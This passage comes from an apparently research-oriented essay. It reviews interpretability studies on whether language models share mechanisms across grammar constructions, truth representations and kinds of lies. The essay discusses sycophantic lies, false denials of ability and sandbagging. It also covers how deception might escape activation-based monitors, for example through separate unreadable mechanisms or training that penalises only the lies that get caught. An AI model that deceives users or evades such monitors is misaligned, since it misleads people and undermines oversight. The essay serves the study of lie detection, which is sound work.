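The measures also differ. Faithfulness falls when a circuit favors the right answer less strongly, while accuracy falls only when the answer changes. In the example with a score of 0.75, the circuit still gives the right answer. So some of the transfers that Rai and colleagues counted as failures might have passed an accuracy test.

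Together, the two studies show that circuit overlap is a poor guide to mechanism. The circuits that failed in both directions in Rai and colleagues' study had a median overlap of 0.45. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, two circuits for the same frequency band did the same work but overlapped less, by 0.39 on average. The studies used different models and search methods, so these numbers are not strictly comparable.

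The level of detail matters here too, because a circuit can appear complete when researchers list its components but incomplete when they list its connections. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions performed poorly by themselves, but accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when the researchers also kept every other connection leading out of the same components.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits might vary. The search for circuits may be unstable, several circuits may reproduce the behaviour equally well, or the model may contain independent pathways. They have direct evidence for the first two, but say their results are only consistent with the third. Only the third could let a lie escape a monitor, since the other two are about how researchers find circuits.

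### What training might favour

The argument from multiple realizability shows that one kind of behaviour can have several mechanisms, but not that deception has several in any particular model. The network experiments show that separate mechanisms sometimes occur, but they used tasks involving copying, names, boxes and sums rather than lies. We can judge how likely separate mechanisms are for deception by considering what training would favour, though much of this is speculation.

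A model's limited capacity favours components that help with several tasks over a separate component for each. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a finding that two tasks shared about 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. Models also learn to predict text before developers train them to be assistants, and that text includes liars with many different motives. A general representation of someone who says what they don't believe would help to predict what all of them say, and later training could draw on it instead of building something new.

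Block adds that the laws of nature limit the number of ways to build something complicated. He calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups can think and talk in Disney films but not in reality. Eyes that evolved separately share some features because every eye needs a transparent part to let in light. An elaborate lie has requirements too, such as keeping track of the truth and of what the listener already knows, and a model may have only a few ways to meet them.

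Other pressures favour separate mechanisms. Natural selection rewards a trait for what it does, not for how it works, and training that rewards only a model's answers does the same. Different lies may also come from different parts of training. Rewarding answers that users like could produce sycophancy, while training a model to refuse requests could produce false denials of ability, and neither process would require the two behaviours to share components. If developers penalised only the lies that a monitor caught, they might also leave the model with the mechanisms that the monitor couldn't read.

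Separation seems especially likely when behaviours depend on different information. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained networks on two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required recalling from memory. Seven of the networks learned both rules, and six of those used different parts for each. The researchers designed the rules to be that different, so we can't infer how often ordinary training has the same effect.

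Larger models also have more room for duplicate pathways. The share of connections that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions fell from 65.5% in the smallest copying model to 15.4% in the largest. The researchers think this reflects growing redundancy, but some of the fall may instead reflect the search for circuits, which was less consistent in larger models.

These pressures don't apply equally to every lie. To defend a false story under questioning, a model needs to represent the truth, keep track of the story and predict the listener's doubts, so we should most expect lies of this sort to share components. A stock denial such as "I can't browse the internet" needs none of these abilities, and a model could learn it as a fixed response to certain requests.

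## Shared and separate mechanisms for grammar in language models

Shared mechanisms are easier to look for in grammar than in deception. Researchers can label a sentence as grammatical without knowing what a model believes or intends. Linguists have also spent decades grouping sentences that look different but seem to follow the same rule, so researchers can check whether a model uses the same components for all the sentences in a group.

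### Sentences that differ by one word

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although objects normally come after the verb. Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after "liked" a gap. The sentence can end at the gap, but if we replace "who" with "that", there is no gap and the sentence needs an object such as "him". These two versions form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the feature under study. We can use them to test whether a model keeps track of the filler. If it does, it should predict a full stop after "liked" when the sentence contains "who" and an object when it contains "that".

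Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied seven filler-gap constructions in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* and counted how often each occurs in 16,622 sentences of English web text.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him. | 308, with "wonder" |
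| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him. | 308, with "know" |
| Direct question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him? | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was… | The boy and the man liked him. | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was… | That the man liked it… | 6 |
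| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy. | 6 |

Linguists largely agree that these constructions have a lot in common, but they agree less about negative polarity items, which are words such as "any" and "ever" that can appear only in certain contexts. "No student bought any fruit" is fine, but "The student bought any fruit" is not. According to an early theory, these words can appear only where a claim about a broad category implies the same claim about a narrower one. If no student bought fruit, then no student bought apples, but a student who bought fruit may not have bought apples. But "any" also appears in questions, such as "Has the student bought any fruit?", which don't fit this rule.

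### Copying activations between sentences

Activation patching tests whether a component carries the information that distinguishes a minimal pair. Researchers run the model on "I know who the man liked" and save its activations. They then run it on "I know that the man liked", replacing one component's output with its saved output. If the model now predicts a full stop instead of "him", that component carries information about the filler, "who". By repeating this for every component, researchers can trace the information through the model.

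Patching replaces everything a component computes, including much that has nothing to do with the filler. Distributed alignment search replaces only the position along one direction. If b is the activation in the sentence being changed, s is the activation in the other sentence, and a is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

b + (s · a − b · a) a

Suppose the direction a is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations b and s are (1, 3) and (4, 2). Along a, b lies at position 3 and s at position 4, so the method moves b one unit along a, to (1.6, 3.8). The search starts with an arbitrary direction. The researchers make this change in many minimal pairs, measure how much probability the model gives to the continuation that fits the other sentence, and adjust the direction to increase that probability, without changing the model.

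Researchers measure the effect by comparing the odds of the two continuations before and after the change. Suppose the model originally gives "him" a probability of 20% and the full stop 2%, and after the change it gives them 4% and 12%. "Him" has gone from ten times as likely as the full stop to a third as likely, so the odds have shifted by a factor of 30. The score is the natural logarithm of that factor, or 3.4. A score of 0 means no effect. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, treat scores of 3 to 6 as emerging or moderate effects and scores above 8 as strong.

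### One direction for seven constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald searched for directions in three open models from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In one experiment, they learned a direction from all but one of the constructions and tested it on the remaining one. A direction that captured only features specific to the training constructions should fail this test.

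They also needed to check that the directions didn't just affect grammar in general or make full stops more likely. One control used subject–verb agreement ("the boy is", "the boys are"), which links words about as far apart but involves no gap. The other used verbs that do or don't take an object, such as "liked" and "ran", which call for the same continuations, "him" or a full stop, without any filler. The directions worked significantly better on the left-out constructions than on either control at every position tested in the single-clause sentences. Results were similar in the larger models.

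But the mechanism was not completely general. Directions worked better when the training and test sentences both concerned people ("who") or both concerned things ("what"), a distinction that isn't part of the usual account of the rule. At the verb, the regression in Boguraev and colleagues' paper implies an average score of about 11.2 for sentences that matched in this way and 6.9 for those that didn't. Whether the construction had been in the training set made no statistically clear difference there, so a change from "who" to "what" mattered more at the verb than a change from a question to a cleft.

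Directions taken from single clauses also worked less well on longer sentences. When the researchers applied them to sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the effect was strong for the first few words, as expected, because nothing up to "nurse" shows that the sentence will have two clauses. The effect fell sharply at "said" and only partly recovered by "liked".

*Causal Drawbridges* (2026) found that a shared mechanism can also operate to different degrees. English speakers generally accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but not "I know what she hates art and loves", although both have a gap after the second of two joined verbs. Boguraev and Mahowald learned directions in three small models from ordinary embedded questions and applied them to 33 patterns of this type. The directions worked better in patterns where a model accepted a gap more readily. The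 models seemed to use the ordinary gap mechanism in all these sentences but to block it partly or almost entirely, depending on the verbs. A signal common to all lies might likewise be weak in some of them.

### The same heads for gaps, different ones for "any"

Several constructions could share a direction in the residual stream even if different components produced it for each, because every component adds its output to the same running total. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) therefore patched individual attention heads and other components. They used the same seven filler-gap constructions, eight contexts that allow "any" or "ever", and a control about capital cities.

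In Pythia 1B, three attention heads contributed heavily to processing all the filler-gap constructions: heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9, counting from zero. These heads move information about the filler to the verb, where later components use it to predict what comes next. The same heads were also important in 20 sentences from real web text. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 12 billion parameters, also had a few heads that contributed to all the constructions.

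Kumon and Yanaka also examined Pythia at six points in training, from 1,000 steps to the final 143,000. The model ended up using the same mechanism for embedded questions and pseudo-clefts, but acquired it more slowly for pseudo-clefts, which are much rarer. Scores in the residual stream had nearly reached their final level by step 4,000 for embedded questions, but were still below it at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts.

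The three heads help with subject–verb agreement as well as filler-gap sentences. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by up to 1.5, the model became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in most of the filler-gap tests where it had room to improve. It also improved on agreement tests in which a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. In the terms that Lindquist and colleagues applied to brain regions, these heads are consistent for filler-gap sentences but not specific to them. If we found a few heads involved in every kind of lie, we would still have to check what else they did.

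Kumon and Yanaka concluded that the model has no unified mechanism for polarity items, in contrast to the previous result. After "no", information about the context reached the end of the sentence in earlier layers than it did in other contexts. The components that mattered most for conditionals ("if") also differed from those that mattered most for superlatives ("the fastest"). The model may lack a unified mechanism because it must combine grammar with meaning, and the relevant meaning varies from context to context.

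But different components may still produce a common signal. Tang (2026), in *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any*, looked for one in 11 other models. Tang averaged the activations for sentences with negation, questions and conditionals, and subtracted the average for sentences that don't allow "any". Removing the resulting direction weakened the effect of negation on "any" in all 11 models, by 21% to 76%. In eight of them, removing it also weakened the effect of "only", "the first to" and "regret", none of which Tang had used to find the direction.

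This result qualifies Kumon and Yanaka's but doesn't contradict it. A model could use separate components to recognise "if" and "only", and both could then write to one direction that makes "any" more likely. But Tang measured activations just before the point where "any" would appear, so this shared direction might represent little more than the expectation that "any" comes next, which every suitable context has to raise somehow.

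Tang's English direction also had limited effect in Mandarin. The Mandarin word *shénme* can mean "something" in roughly the contexts that allow "any", and also after words such as "perhaps", where English doesn't allow "any". Removing the English direction weakened the effect of Mandarin negation in only four models. In four others, even a direction learned from Mandarin had no detectable effect, so those models can't be used to test whether the two languages share a signal. Of the seven models where the Mandarin direction worked, only one met Tang's criteria for a shared signal.

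Kumon and Yanaka also concluded that alignment search can overfit, which means learning features of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. When they trained directions on one vocabulary and sentence template and tested them on another, the directions failed to generalise, although patching gave similar results for both sets of sentences. Alignment search worked better when they applied it to individual heads. Patching involves no training, so it can't overfit in this way. They also found a common mechanism for filler-gap sentences using patching, so the main conclusion of Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald still holds, but their scores may depend on their narrow set of sentences.

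### Agreement in one language and in many

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, covered far more of English grammar but used a simpler method. They used 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, with each set testing one grammatical phenomenon. In each of seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they found the 1% of units (single numbers in the residual stream) that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon.

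Phenomena involving agreement used many of the same units. Different tests of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") shared 69% of their units on average, and different tests of subject–verb agreement shared 40%. The overlap between different types of agreement was 15–23%, compared with 6–8% between agreement and other phenomena. The tests that linguists group under quantifiers had almost no units in common. No unit appeared in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena in any model, so there was no sign of a general grammar unit.

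The overlap across types of agreement is less impressive than it looks. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also swapped nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences to change the meaning while keeping the grammar intact. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, nearly as much as some types of agreement overlapped with each other. The units' effect on accuracy also varied widely between models. Switching off the top units for a phenomenon reduced accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the average drop was 20.9 points in Gemma and only 0.8 in DeepSeek.

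Low overlap between circuits doesn't prove that mechanisms are separate either. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) traced circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half the tasks tested linguistic form, such as grammar, and half tested abilities such as reasoning and factual knowledge. The circuits for form tasks overlapped little with one another, but they performed one another's tasks better than they performed the reasoning and knowledge tasks. As with the circuits for copying words, components that looked different could have similar functions.

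Comparisons across languages help show when grammatical mechanisms are shared. Spanish verbs change with the subject, while Swedish verbs don't. English present-tense verbs mostly stay the same, but "I walk" becomes "she walks". Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched attention heads in six models and compared the results across 29 languages. The models relied on similar heads for languages in which the verb changes. The results for English were closer to those for these languages in cases like "she walks" than in cases like "I walk". Both cases are in English, so the need to mark agreement explains the difference better than a general similarity between languages does.

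*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) applied alignment search to number agreement, pronoun gender and filler-gap sentences across fifteen languages and four models. Directions learned in one language worked in others, and worked better the more similar the languages were in structure. For number agreement and filler-gap sentences, the directions still generally beat the controls on new continuation words, which partly addresses the worry about overfitting. But languages with similar grammar also tend to have related words and share tokens, so it's unclear how much of the transfer came from grammar alone. Shared tokens can't explain all of it, because some transfer occurred between languages with different scripts.

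### What might predict sharing

These experiments suggest the hypothesis that a model is more likely to use one mechanism for two behaviours if they require the same computation, if they involve similar surface cues, or if one is too rare for the model to learn a separate mechanism. None of the experiments tested this hypothesis as a whole.

The best-supported explanation is that behaviours share a mechanism when they require the same computation. It fits the results on English verbs and filler-gap sentences, and the finding by Bayat Makou and colleagues that models copy rare and common words in the same way. But it makes predictions only if we can say which behaviours require the same computation before we look inside the model. For example, someone who accepted the early theory of "any" would have expected one mechanism for all its contexts, but Kumon and Yanaka found several.

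Surface cues also matter. The difference between "who" and "what" weakened transfer even within a single construction, and Desai and Nair found a similar effect in a much smaller model. It is less clear whether such cues determine which mechanism a model uses or only affect how well a learned direction fits that mechanism.

Frequency has the weakest support as an explanation for shared mechanisms. In the study of seven constructions, rare ones tended to respond well to directions learned from others, and directions learned from common ones had a weak tendency to work on the rest. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald suggested that models process rare constructions by reusing mechanisms developed for common ones. But directions learned from relative clauses, the most common construction, transferred poorly, and topicalization, one of the rarest, didn't respond much to directions learned from other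 constructions. The researchers attributed both exceptions to the constructions' lack of similarity to the others, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

Desai and Nair then tested the idea on a small model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 12. They expected directions learned from common direct questions to transfer better to rare topicalized sentences than the other way around. Instead, transfer was better from topicalized sentences to questions (average score 7.8) than from questions to topicalized sentences (6.2), though the difference disappeared with further training. Across languages, Boguraev and colleagues could check the effect of the amount of training data in only one model. In that model, the amount of data predicted transfer less consistently than a language's similarity to the others did.

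### From grammar to lies

If the hypothesis holds for lies, the components a model uses to lie should depend less on the lie's topic than on how the model produces it. Suppose a model knows the capital of Australia and the boiling point of water, but gives a wrong answer about each to please the user. Both lies require it to retrieve the right answer and replace it, so they should share components that a stock denial of an ability might not use. Everyday categories of lies would then be an unreliable guide to mechanism, since two sycophantic answers could require different computations, while a sycophantic answer and a sabotaged one could require the same computation.

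If detectors rely on surface cues, they would generalise less well than the mechanism they detect. A direction learned from lies about the world might be worse at detecting lies about the model's own actions, such as "I didn't use the tip", even if the model produced both kinds in the same way. If rare behaviours do reuse mechanisms from common ones, unusual lies might rely on what the model learned from text about liars. That would help people designing monitors, but it depends on the least certain part of the hypothesis.

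Another possibility, suggested by the results for "any", is that different circuits produce different lies but all write to the same direction. But we have less reason to expect this for lies than for grammar. Every context that allows "any" has to make the same word more likely, so the separate circuits must converge somewhere before the output. Lies have no such shared word, and two lies may have nothing in common in the output except that the model believes neither.

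There are other reasons to doubt that results about grammar will apply to deception. Fillers and gaps are very common in the text a model learns to predict, and the model gets feedback on every word it predicts. The later training that turns a model into an assistant often rewards whole answers, so lies learned then would get less precise feedback. Most of the grammar experiments also used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many of those models had no training as assistants.

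Minimal pairs are harder to construct for lies than for grammar. Changing "who" to "that" alters a sentence's grammar and little else, but to turn an honest answer into a lie, researchers usually have to add an instruction or an incentive, which may change many activations unrelated to lying. Keeping the incentive and varying only whether the user can check the answer would come closer to a minimal pair.

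With such pairs, researchers could take the outputs of heads from a run in which the model flatters a user and patch them into a run in which it gives an honest opinion. They could then patch the same heads while the model answers questions about its abilities. If this produced both flattery and false denials, it would be the same sort of evidence Kumon and Yanaka found for gaps. If it produced only flattery, the two kinds of lie might still share a direction, which researchers would need to search for separately.

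## Whether models represent truth in one way or several

A monitor that caught lies by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs would need a way to read those beliefs. This would be easiest if true statements differed from false ones along a single direction in the model's activations, whatever the statements were about. Researchers call such a direction a truth direction, and they have disagreed for several years about whether language models have one.

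### Early probes and the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about five topics, such as animals and cities, and found that the probes also worked fairly well on a sixth. Collin Burns and colleagues did without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a probe whose probabilities for the two, p and q, made this quantity as small as possible:

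(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term is small when the probe is confident.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both kinds of probe on Meta's LLaMA 30B. At the last layer, probes trained with labels on other topics correctly classified 83% of statements about science, but only 41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", where guessing would have scored about 50%. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 53%. Probes trained without labels scored between 50% and 57%. Such a probe can reduce the formula to zero by giving 1 to every statement without a "not" and 0 to every statement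 with one, and most of them had learned to do roughly that.

A probe learns whatever predicts its labels. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that many properties nearly coincide with truth in a list of simple factual statements. For example, the true statements may also be the ones most people believe, or the ones that are easy to check online.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that the probability a model assigns to a text could explain the trouble with negation. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlated strongly with the probability Llama 2 70B assigned to the text (0.85). For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model still rated "France" the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detected familiar pairings of words would therefore label true negated statements false and false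 ones true. But Marks and Tegmark thought that larger models also represented something closer to truth. They compared claims that one number is larger than another with claims that one is smaller. The direction separating true from false claims was opposite for the two types in the 13-billion-parameter model, but the same in the 70-billion-parameter model.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposes that models represent truth in two dimensions. True statements differ from false ones along both directions, but negating the statements reverses the difference along only one of them. If g is the difference that stays the same and p is the one that reverses, true and false statements differ by g + p when affirmative and by g − p when negated. This matches Case 1 of the toy model, with negation in place of a change of setting. To classify a statement, Bürger et al. reduce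 its activation to two numbers, one for truth and one for polarity (whether the statement is negated), and fit a classifier to them, as described in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the same pattern in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones, while a general direction scored 0.95 on the negated ones. The cosine between the two differences, g + p and g − p, was −0.42. If the two differences are equally long, p is about 1.6 times as long as g, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements would depend more on p, the part that reverses, than on g.

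### Different layers and different models

The model may represent truth in two dimensions only partway through its computation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements got almost all negated statements backwards, but in the middle layers they worked on both. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. In later layers the general direction dominated.

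Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failures on negated statements were due more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's finding that larger models have more general truth directions.

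But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and they tested only one layer of each model. In Llama-3.1-8B they tested layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found truth and polarity still mixed in the chat version of the same model. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect how far each model's computation had progressed by the chosen layer.

### Harder questions and the model's own answers

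Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work a model had to do to judge a statement. Probes trained on simple facts about cities worked on pairs of facts joined by "and", but not on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on the same kind of claim about two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

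One explanation is that models represent the truth of harder claims differently. Another is that the model often didn't know whether those claims were true, so there was no belief for a probe to detect. In one condition, even a probe trained on sums with three operations scored only 0.59 on them. The researchers did not check the model's own answers, so we can't tell how many failures were due to ignorance.

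The truth direction also changed when the researchers asked the model to judge a statement. When they put "Is the following correct?" before the simple facts, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Different wordings of the question produced similar directions. A model may therefore process a statement differently when evaluating it than when only reading it, and neither is quite the same as making the statement to a user.

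In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They used seven sets of questions, including general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed between different subjects. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. A probe trained on six sets together did considerably worse on the seventh than one trained on that set, and no weighted combination of separate probes for the other six closed the gap.

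This is good evidence against a universal signal for correct answers, but weaker evidence about lying. A wrong answer is usually a mistake rather than a lie, so the model may represent it as true. The probes may have been detecting uncertainty, and a model could be uncertain about a sum and a disease for different reasons.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work for all kinds of statement to others that work for only one. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five kinds of truth:

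- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

They inserted most of the statements as the model's reply to a request for a fact. In the ethical examples, the user described something someone did, and the inserted reply stated that the action was or wasn't wrong.

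The researchers also created a set of sycophantic lies. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and recorded its answers, then asked again with a biography of an expert who favoured one answer. If the expert favoured a different answer and the model switched to it, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. In the matching honest example, the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model repeated it. Since the model agreed with the expert in both cases, a probe couldn't tell the two apart by detecting agreement.

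The researchers created what they call expectation-inverted lies by instructing the model to pretend to be dishonest and then inserting true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies because the user had asked for false ones.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | The same kind | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The kinds of truth | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
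| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All kinds together | Each kind | Close to the best single probe |

Probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another and to some of the earlier deception tests, which included insider trading and sandbagging. One possible reason is that the researchers made many of their false statements by adding "not" to true ones, so a probe could partly rely on that word. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ethical examples also transferred, and in those a "not" can make the reply either true or false.

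The score of 0.28 is mostly a result of the labels. If we swapped them, so that false statements counted as dishonest, the same probe would score 0.72. The swapped labels are arguably the right ones, because a true statement made in defiance of an instruction to lie isn't a lie in the usual sense. The score of about 0.55 in the other direction is more interesting, because on these examples a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for doing what the user expects should score near 1. The instruction to be dishonest therefore seems to have disrupted the signal the probes relied on.

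Truth probes may have failed on sycophantic lies because the model knew that its new answer was false but represented this in an unfamiliar way. Or the model may have changed its mind, in which case a truth probe was right not to react. Ying and colleagues tried to rule out changes of mind by using only questions that the model had originally answered with over 50% confidence, or only ones it had answered correctly, and got similar results. But the model adopted the expert's answer only 8.5% of the time, and more often when it was less confident, as we would expect if it was sometimes persuaded. The probe trained on these examples doesn't show which explanation is right, because it could have succeeded by detecting that the expert disagreed with the model's original answer.

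### Directions that look different but give similar scores

Ying and colleagues compared the probes using a version of cosine similarity that takes account of how the activations vary:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activation values vary, separately and together. Suppose u is (1, 1) and v is (1, −1), so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the two activation values are independent, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, then uᵀΣv is 9 − 1 = 8, while uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv are both 9 + 1 = 10, so the weighted cosine is 0.8. The probes differ only in the sign of the weight on the second value, which varies little, so they rank most cases in a similar order.

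The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is partly to be expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data and another gives highly correlated scores, the second must do well too. The weighted cosine therefore predicts transfer but doesn't show why two kinds of truth are alike.

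It does show that the ordinary cosine can be misleading. Definitional probes worked almost perfectly on empirical statements even though the ordinary cosines between most pairs of probes were near zero. The low cosines that Azizian and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that models represent truth in separate ways, and the failures of transfer they found are better evidence.

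### Erasing truth one direction at a time

To look for general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues used concept erasure. They trained a pooled probe on all the kinds of statement, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. If v is a direction of length 1, removing it from an activation h leaves

h − (h · v)v

They found five perpendicular directions in this way, and each worked across all kinds. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After removing these five directions and those shared by only some kinds, they trained new probes on one kind at a time. Most of these probes worked well on their own kind and scored near chance on the others, so the model's activations contain some information about truth that is specific to each kind.

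Some or all of the five general directions could represent the same property. Suppose true and false statements differ by (1, 1), but the second number is so noisy that a probe relies only on the first. Removing the first number still leaves a difference of 1 in the second, which a new probe can use to detect the same property.

The researchers also used LEACE to erase one kind of truth so that no linear probe could detect it. Probes retrained on the other kinds still worked almost perfectly on the statements they were trained on, but no longer transferred to some of the others. Ying and colleagues concluded that different kinds of truth use partly overlapping sets of directions. That is plausible, but LEACE removes only one dimension for a yes-or-no property. Even two kinds of truth with very similar directions would probably differ slightly in the remaining 8,191 dimensions, and a new probe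 could use that difference.

### What changes when a model becomes an assistant

Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on factual kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies better in base models than in chat models, which have had further training (post-training) to make them assistants. AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. The two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar difference, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

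They suggest that this change might explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But the sycophancy could also have come first. If post-training taught models a new way of pleasing users, that could have made sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods.

Post-training barely changes the truth direction for simple facts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to the chat version. Across six sets of facts, these probes were at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than probes trained on the chat version itself, and on some sets they were more accurate. The refusal direction transferred less well. Adding its own refusal direction made the chat model refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

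These results are compatible with Ying and colleagues', because post-training could leave a model's representation of geography intact while changing what happens when an expert gets the geography wrong. But truth directions may not always survive training. Cooney and colleagues found that lie detectors based on activations did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

### Steering towards the truth

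Ying and colleagues tested whether their truth directions affect what a model says. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and measured how strongly it preferred the correct answer to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The measure is

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They then added a multiple of one truth direction to the activations at layer 15 and measured the change. The 14 directions specific to one dataset raised the measure by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

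These effects are small. If the correct answer was originally four times as likely as the wrong one, a rise of 0.05 makes it 4.2 times as likely and a fall of 0.07 makes it 3.7 times as likely. The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11, and minimal when it favoured the wrong one. So the specific directions mostly strengthened correct answers and did little to correct mistakes. Because the effects are so small, it would help to compare them with the effect of a random direction of the same length.

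Ying and colleagues give two explanations for the general direction's poor performance. One is that the test involved only factual questions, whereas the general direction also reflects sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, which supports this explanation. The other is that the general direction is only a combination of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones. If so, a monitor could read the general direction, but steering along it wouldn't make the model more truthful.

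The explanations overlap, since a combination of factual and sycophantic directions would mix helpful components with harmful ones. But they predict different results on other tests. If the choice of questions was the problem, the general direction might help on a mix of factual questions and questions that encourage flattery. If the model doesn't use the general direction, changing the questions shouldn't help, except through the specific directions that the general one contains.

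Du and colleagues achieved much larger effects by having a model reply "TRUE" or "FALSE" to statements. For statements about cities, adding a truth direction from the base model to the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B moved its answer about 90% of the way from the original to complete confidence in the opposite one. But they had measured that direction just before the model replied, so it may partly be a direction for saying the word "TRUE". The result also doesn't show that the direction controls which statements the model makes, only its verdicts on statements it is shown.

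### A shared variable or a sum

The pooled probe's success could come from a common signal or, as in Case 2 of the toy model, from a sum of unrelated directions. Azizian and colleagues thought their own pooled probe was such a sum, because it did about as well as a probe made by adding the separate probes' weights. They argue that directions that overlapped much would have interfered with one another. But directions interfere only if they partly oppose each other. If all seven probes had pointed in the same direction, their sum would have pointed that way too and worked just as well, so the similar performance is no evidence for either view.

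Training a probe on one kind of statement and testing it on another is more informative than pooling the two in training. A probe trained only on definitions can't be a sum of directions for definitions and empirical facts, so its AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts suggests that the two share a signal. There is much less evidence that sycophantic lies share it. Factual probes scored 0.62 on those lies, which corresponds to a gap of 0.43 when converted as in the toy model. A probe trained on the lies themselves scored at least 0.95, a gap of at least 2.33, so the factual probes captured less than a fifth of the available separation. The general direction probably combines a variable shared by simple statements with a largely separate signal for sycophantic lies, which the pooled training added.

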